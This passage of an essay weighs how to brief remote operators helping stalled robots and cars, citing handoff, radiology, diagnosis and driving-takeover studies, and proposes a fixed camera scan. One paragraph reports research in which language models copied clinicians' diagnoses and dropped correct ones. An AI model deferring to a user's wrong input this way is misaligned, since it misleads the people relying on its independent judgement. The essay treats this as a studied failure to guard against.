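Hospitals have tested changes to handoff formats on a much larger scale. The best-known format is I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor summarises what she has heard.

*Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* (Huber, Moyano and Blondon, 2024) cites the 2014 multicentre study, which estimated that medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm to patients by 30%. The hospitals introduced the I-PASS format together with training, supervision and other changes, so the format alone may not account for the full reduction.

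*Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward* (Tam, Nijjar and colleagues, 2018) reports less encouraging results from a randomised trial in Vancouver. Nine ward teams received training in a different format, with rules for which patients to discuss and a fixed time and quiet place to do it, while nine other teams continued as before. The trained teams handed over about a third more patients, and the night doctors ordered more tests and treatments. Reviewers found errors in the care of 12 of 250 patients (4.8%) handed over by the trained teams, compared with 8 of 196 (4.1%) for the others.

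There were so few errors that the confidence interval runs from about half to almost three times the usual error rate. That range includes the 23% reduction, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The training also changed which patients the teams handed over, so the two groups of patients may have had different risks of an error.

Neither overall figure measures whether incoming doctors corrected wrong diagnoses. Tam and colleagues used error definitions consistent with those of the I-PASS study, and counted diagnostic errors together with medication errors, procedural errors and falls. A total like this could improve because fewer patients missed a dose, even if doctors accepted wrong diagnoses as often as before. To measure correction, researchers would have to identify the diagnoses that were wrong at handoff, then record how many the next doctor changed and how soon.

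Parts of I-PASS might help with this. Contingency planning asks the outgoing doctor to say what might go wrong and what to do about it, so "if the fever returns, reconsider the diagnosis" would fit there. Doctors without training often leave this step out. When Huber and colleagues analysed 177 simulated handoffs by 30 doctors in Geneva, most of whom had never learned a handoff format, 54% included no such planning. Software could complete this step in every handoff, but it might repeat the same sentence each time.

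The receiver's summary is less likely to expose a wrong cause, because it checks only whether the receiver understood the briefing. An operator can correctly repeat "wet box" even if the box is strapped to the shelf. Only one of the 30 Geneva doctors summarised a patient back, and she did so for just one case. All of them asked questions, which could do more good if some were about how the outgoing doctor knew what they reported.

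### The stockroom briefing in four lines

The briefing for the failed lift could combine several of these changes.

| Line | Text |
|---|---|
| Observed | Hands closed, pulled up, slid off the box. |
| Inferred | Box surface may be wet. A fixed box would give the same readings. |
| Not observed | Behind the robot; far side of the box; source of any water. |
| Look here first | Behind the robot, then all round the box. |

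The last line directs the operator somewhere other than the supposed wet patch, because sending her there would act like a cue in the search experiments and could draw her attention away from the rest of the room. The order of the lines may matter less, since the Japanese interns made about the same number of errors whether they heard the diagnosis first or last.

In version A, the second line includes a possible cause other than water, and the last line is an instruction to look round the box, where the operator should see the strap. The second line depends on the designer realising that a fixed box produces the same readings. If the designer had thought only of water and weight, that line would read "wet or too heavy" and might mislead her. She could still find the strap by looking round the box, but would have less reason to recognise it as the cause.

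In version B, the operator reads in the third line that nothing has checked the area behind the robot, and in the fourth that she should look there. If the robot has a camera she can turn, she should see the worker. If it doesn't, she can still act on the warning by asking the store to check the aisle or finding a way to avoid moving backwards.

The leak is harder for the briefing to flag because it appears in the picture as a dark streak, so software that calculates only which areas the cameras cover would count the shelf as observed. The phrase "Source of any water" might prompt the operator to look up, but only because the named cause happens to involve water. A bottle balanced on the edge of another shelf would be in full view, but the software wouldn't recognise it and none of the four lines would mention it. The briefing can list places that no sensor covered much more easily than things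 that the sensors recorded but the software didn't recognise.

### Extra seconds and warnings that people stop reading

The original line has six words and the new version has 48, including its labels. At four words a second, the new version takes 12 seconds to read instead of 1.5. Over a shift of 50 calls, the operator spends almost nine more minutes reading briefings before looking at anything else.

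Twelve seconds is also long compared with an ordinary takeover. *Conditionally and highly automated vehicle handover* (Clark, Stanton and Revell) cites a study in which drivers with no time limit took about 2 to 26 seconds to take control of an automated car, with a median of 4.6 seconds. An operator helping a stopped robot often has more time than that, but her employer may measure how quickly she finishes each call.

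The extra time could be worthwhile for a dangerous machine. Suppose the new lines reduce the share of hidden hazards that operators miss from 50% to 30%. If there were 20 such hazards in 1,000 stops, operators would find four more, with about 44 minutes of extra reading for each additional hazard found. That seems reasonable for a heavy robot that works around people, but probably not for a small robot that stacks crisps.

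A shorter briefing may provide most of the benefit. "Slipped; wet or fixed. Behind robot unseen" is seven words, one more than the original. It leaves out the evidence and the instruction to look, which the system could show when the operator asks for them. A company could compare the short and long versions before assuming that the extra detail is useful.

Repetition is harder to solve. If the robot never has a rear camera, "behind the robot" will appear in the third line on every call, and after a few hundred calls an operator may no longer read it. Even in a short experiment, putting the word "Verify" beside every instruction made no significant difference to Skitka's students. Showing only what has changed, such as a camera that failed this morning, would reduce the repetition, but it would also remove the warning the operator needs in version B, where the worker is in a permanent blind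 spot.

Permanent blind spots may be better shown in a drawing than in the briefing's text. Nick and colleagues' workstation already has a drawing of the scene from above, and a similar drawing of the stockroom could shade every area the sensors don't cover. When the operator planned the robot's path, she would then see that it was about to back into a shaded area. Software could also prevent the robot from reversing until she had turned a camera towards that area, although a hurried operator could do this without taking in what the camera showed.

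## Having the operator look before relying on the briefing

However well a company words its briefings, an operator can still accept the stated cause and pull the box. The company could instead have her look round the stockroom and record her own explanation before her screen shows the suggested cause, "box surface probably wet".

An operator who looks first gathers her own evidence and has her own answer to compare with the software's. The Japanese interns did not, and moving the diagnosis to the end of the message made no detectable difference to them.

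### Judging first and seeing the machine's view second

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists which of 33 findings they could see in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI tool flagged any finding it estimated to be at least 60% likely. Eleven radiologists saw the flags together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their answers before seeing the flags, and could then revise them.

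Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases and a customised GPT-4. One group could use it from the start. The other group answered first, pasted their answers into GPT-4 and then kept or revised them. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a study, led by Filippo Pesapane, of six breast radiologists. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category to see how often the radiologists would follow them.

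| Task and measure | Judged first | Saw the machine's view first or with the case |
|---|---|---|
| Dog X-rays: reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 65% | 71% |
| Dog X-rays: overall accuracy | 90% | 91% |
| Written cases: average score | 82% | 85% |
| Written cases: average time | 688 seconds | 631 seconds |
| Mammograms: wrong advice swayed the radiologist | 34% | 36% |

Judging first made the veterinary radiologists less dependent on the AI. The clearest evidence comes from findings near the 60% cut-off, where the AI's estimates were nearly the same but only some were flagged. A flag raised the chance that a radiologist reported the finding by about 24 percentage points in the group that saw flags from the start, and by 11 points in the group that judged first. The extra reliance was mostly on non-urgent findings. An operator may likewise be least careful with a failed lift that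 looks routine.

None of these trials shows that judging first makes people more accurate overall. The 3-point gap in the written cases could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who used the AI from the start scored 8.9 points higher (*p* = 0.026). The two mammogram figures measure slightly different things, since the 34% counts correct first readings that a radiologist changed to match wrong advice, while the 36% may include some errors the radiologists would have made anyway.

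The best order probably depends on how often the software is right. On dog X-ray findings that experts usually agree on, seeing the AI's flags from the start raised accuracy from 94% to 96% when the AI was right and lowered it from 66% to 62% when it was wrong. If these small differences are real, showing the flags immediately is better whenever the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. The dog X-ray tool was right 94% of the time. The general-purpose models that Pathak and Krishna tested on failed grasps were right about half the time at best, so an operator who received their diagnoses would do better to look first.

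Two other experiments found conflicting effects of order on agreement. In *First Impressions* (2026), an AI summary of product reviews influenced shoppers' ratings more when they saw it before the reviews than after. But *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that physicians who used a diagnostic agent in a separate step agreed with it more than those who worked alongside it throughout. That comparison involved only 11 physicians, and all the trainees were in the second group.

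Looking first may not take much longer. Fogliato and colleagues found that both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, though individuals' times varied so much that the researchers could have missed a difference of a minute. In the written cases, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant once Everett and colleagues excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

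### Whether people change their minds

An operator who commits to an answer before reading the briefing may anchor on that answer instead. The radiologists who judged the dog X-rays before seeing the AI's flags later changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed. Reopening a finished image takes effort, and a flag doesn't show why a second look is worthwhile.

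Doctors given the written cases revised much more. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The difference could be because they had to confirm or change their answers, or because the AI usually gave them a written comparison of its reasoning and theirs.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, readers also interpreted images before seeing the AI's advice. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. By the break-even calculation from the clinical trials, the advice would help overall if it were right more than about 26% of the time. Wrong advice lowered students' accuracy more, by 9.6 points, so their break-even rate is about 42%. These figures compare late advice with no advice, so they don't show whether early advice would have been better or worse.

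A company could get more correct diagnoses by handling disagreements between the operator and the software well. Suppose that in 100 failed lifts the operator alone would find the right cause in 80 and the software in 70, and that their errors are unrelated. Both would be right in 56 lifts, only the operator in 24, only the software in 14, and neither in 6. If she never changes her answer, she gets 80 right, the same as without the briefing. If she always accepts the software's answer, she gets 70. If she looks at the box again whenever they disagree, and correctly settles 30 of the 38 lifts where only one of them is right, she gets 86.

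*Beyond AI advice* (2026) instead proposes that the person and the AI judge each case separately, with a second person deciding when they disagree. The robot company would need a second operator on at least 38 calls in 100. The method would also fail when the same clue misleads both the person and the AI. If hands slide off a strapped box, the software and the operator could both conclude that the box is wet, and nobody would ask for a second opinion.

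Agreement can also be falsely reassuring. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some radiology residents became more or less confident after seeing the AI's output but did not change their reading. They mostly said this was because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. In version B, an operator who has correctly recorded "wet" might feel surer of the whole situation when the briefing agrees, even though the briefing contains no information about the worker.

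People may find software easier to contradict than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds that a second radiologist reached the right decision after a wrong first reading were about twice as high when that reading came from AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a person did (85.0%), because the AI raised too many false alarms at the chosen setting.

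The software must also reach its diagnosis before it receives the operator's. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently. But in a sample of cases where doctors pasted in their answers, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen a doctor's answers.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) found in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* that this copying can do harm. They tested 21 configurations of eight language models on 61 published cases. Giving the models a clinician's list that omitted the right diagnosis made them, on average, 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it themselves. The drop was almost 30 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and close to zero for the most resistant models. A robot company can avoid the problem by saving the software's diagnosis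 as soon as the robot stops. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests a similar safeguard for clinics but describes it as untested.

### Forced pauses and criticism

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three ways of making people think before they accept advice. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to ask for the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer before seeing it.

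When the AI was wrong, people working alone chose the right ingredient 49% of the time. People who saw its suggestion immediately did so 8% of the time, and people who faced one of the three obstacles did so 27% of the time. The obstacles therefore prevented a little under half of the loss in accuracy, with no significant difference among the three.

Across all the questions, however, people with an obstacle scored about the same as those without one (57% against 56%). These averages imply the obstacles lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right. People also tended to dislike the designs that protected them most.

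The group that answered first probably began with about as many right answers as people working alone. If its final accuracy was close to the 27% average, many members must have abandoned a right answer for a wrong suggestion. The veterinary radiologists did the opposite. People with little expertise may defer too easily and experts too rarely. If so, new and experienced operators would need different advice about disagreements.

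Researchers also disagree about what makes a pause useful. Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical studies in which checklists, diagnostic time-outs (planned pauses to reconsider the diagnosis) and similar measures at the moment of decision worked better than teaching doctors about bias. But Mamede and colleagues attributed the success of the residents they studied mainly to knowing what distinguishes the diseases, not to longer deliberation.

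That result doesn't prove that teaching the distinguishing features would help, because the researchers measured what the residents knew and didn't randomly choose some of them to be taught. Skitka randomly assigned training about bias, but it reduced only commission errors. I expect a pause to help an operator only if it comes with a question she can answer by looking, such as "What could be holding this box?", because ten seconds in front of a locked screen alone gives her nothing new to think about.

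Software can also put the question to the operator by criticising her answer. Everett and colleagues cite programs from the early 1980s that commented on a physician's plan instead of supplying one. In the stockroom, the operator might record "wet" and receive the reply, "The box did not move at all. Check whether something is holding it." Such software would make no comment on most calls, so it would take less time than a briefing on every call.

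The trial with written cases can't show how well criticism alone works, because the doctors received the AI's own diagnoses along with its comments on theirs. An AI critic can flag only what its data contradict. If the operator records "wet" and no comment follows, she may take the silence as approval of both her diagnosis and her plan to step back.

### Finding a hazard that nobody mentioned

So far, the operator has only thought harder about the box. To find the worker, she has to look elsewhere, and she can be discouraged from doing so when the system flags nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study of radiologists' eye movements. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39%. The readers also looked less often and for less time. This is a good reason to have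 the operator finish her own search before any of the software's marks appear.

People who take over quickly miss a lot even when they know they need to look. Schwindt, von Graevenitz and Abendroth (2023), in *Situational Awareness in the Context of Automated Driving*, had 32 people read on a phone or tablet in a driving simulator while the car drove itself for about ten minutes. The car then signaled them to take over and displayed a countdown. Shortly before the countdown ended, the experimenters paused the simulation and asked 21 questions about the scene.

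After a scenario with an accident ahead, the typical driver correctly answered 75% of the questions about the cause of the takeover and 50% of those about surrounding vehicles. After a scenario with roadworks, the figures were 40% and 50%. Drivers did better on facts that other people had rated as important for a safe takeover, so they were choosing sensibly what to look at, but they still got half the questions about surrounding vehicles wrong.

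The evidence for prompting an operator to look round is indirect. It comes mainly from search experiments in which people who expected a second target looked for longer. Schwindt and colleagues did not test such a prompt, and their drivers' overall awareness didn't predict how well they drove afterwards. Skitka's general training to stay alert had little effect, so a prompt probably needs to name a place or a kind of object.

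Hazard-perception training similarly teaches drivers to check places where a hazard could be hidden. A company could adapt this training for its operators but would have to test it again, because turning a remote camera is slower and more deliberate than turning one's head.

### A scan for the stockroom

The table sets out one possible scan. The times are guesses that a company would need to check on its own equipment.

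| Step | View | What the operator does | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Behind the robot and along its way out | Looks for people | 4 |
| 2 | Left and right | Looks for people and moving vehicles | 4 |
| 3 | The shelves above and the floor below | Looks for liquid and loose objects | 4 |
| 4 | The box, from every side the camera can reach | Decides why the lift failed and records it | 6 |
| 5 | The briefing | Compares its named cause with hers | 2 |
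| 6 | Behind the robot again, just before it moves | Looks for people | 2 |

The operator should find the worker in step 1, the leak in step 3 and the strap in step 4. The order is fixed so that she doesn't have to decide on each call whether to look at the back of the robot. She checks blind areas before the robot moves because a lack of warnings doesn't mean those areas are clear. If her camera can't show one of them, she should treat it as occupied until someone in the store has checked it.

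Only the named cause and any suggested remedy have to wait until the operator has looked. A warning about a forklift that the sensors have detected should appear at once, along with a list of the areas the sensors don't cover.

Step 6 repeats the look behind the robot because people move. Suppose someone is there 2% of the time and stays for 20 seconds on average, with the length of each stay varying at random. Immediately after a clear look, the chance that someone is there is close to zero. It rises to about 0.45% after five seconds and 1.3% after 20 seconds, and is almost back to 2% after a minute. If she studies the box for a minute, her first look will be nearly worthless by the time the robot steps back. The first look is still useful for finding someone likely to stay, such as a worker mopping the floor, while there is time to choose another way out.

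Steps 1, 2, 3 and 6 add 14 seconds to a call compared with going straight to the box, which is almost 12 minutes over a shift of 50 calls. An employer who wants operators to take these steps can't also judge them mainly on speed.

### When there is no time for a full scan

Most stockroom robots can hold still for 22 seconds, though perhaps not while holding a heavy crate over someone's head. A car moving at 30 mph travels almost 300 metres in that time. According to Schwindt and colleagues, earlier studies generally assumed that drivers have about eight seconds to take over, but one by Merat and others found that they can need up to 40 seconds to regain full control. In Schwindt and colleagues' own simulator, the drivers who intervened fastest also braked and accelerated hardest. A remote operator can complete the scan only if the car first stops somewhere safe or its software keeps driving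 while she looks.

A car stopped in a live lane can be hit while the operator looks around. Suppose the chance of that is 1 in 10,000 per second, so a 20-second scan adds a risk of 0.2%. Suppose also that a person is hidden near the car in 2% of stops, and that moving off without looking would hit that person a quarter of the time. A scan that always found the person would remove a risk of 0.5%, so it would be worth the wait if the two kinds of collision were equally serious. On a faster road, where the chance of being hit might be 1 in 2,000 per second, the same scan would add a risk of 1% and do more harm than good.

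The operator could then look only at the path the car is about to take. That might take four seconds, adding 0.2% on the faster road, and should reveal most of the people the car could hit. On a railway crossing with a train coming, even four seconds may be too long. A company should decide in advance where to use the short scan and where to skip scanning, because an agent whose exchanges usually last seconds can't work this out during a call.

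### When the scan becomes a ritual

After hundreds of empty aisles, an operator may turn the camera through every view without taking anything in, and the camera log will still show a complete scan on every call. If a worker is behind the robot in 2% of stops, the operator will find one about once in a 50-call shift. If good sensors already catch most of these workers, she may go 16 shifts without finding one the sensors missed.

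A company could check for this by mixing recordings of failed lifts into the normal queue, some with a dummy behind the robot, and counting how many dummies operators report before they try to move the robot. Because the lifts are recorded, a dummy can't distract anyone from a real person in the aisle. If an operator missed a dummy while the camera was turned away from it, she skipped part of the scan. If the camera was pointing at it, she looked without noticing, and a rule that forces her to turn the camera will not help. Asking "How many people can you see?" might help more than a button marked "clear", because the answer changes from call to call.

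The hazards should include bottles, leaks and trailing cables as well as dummies, or operators may learn to look only for dummies. The company should also count false alarms, since an operator could catch every hazard by reporting one on every call.

An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of hazards found, from 80% in the first month to 65% in the sixth, would require recordings with about 135 planted hazards in each of those months, or three for each of 45 operators. Each operator would have too few results to be judged individually. The recordings would also have to arrive unannounced.
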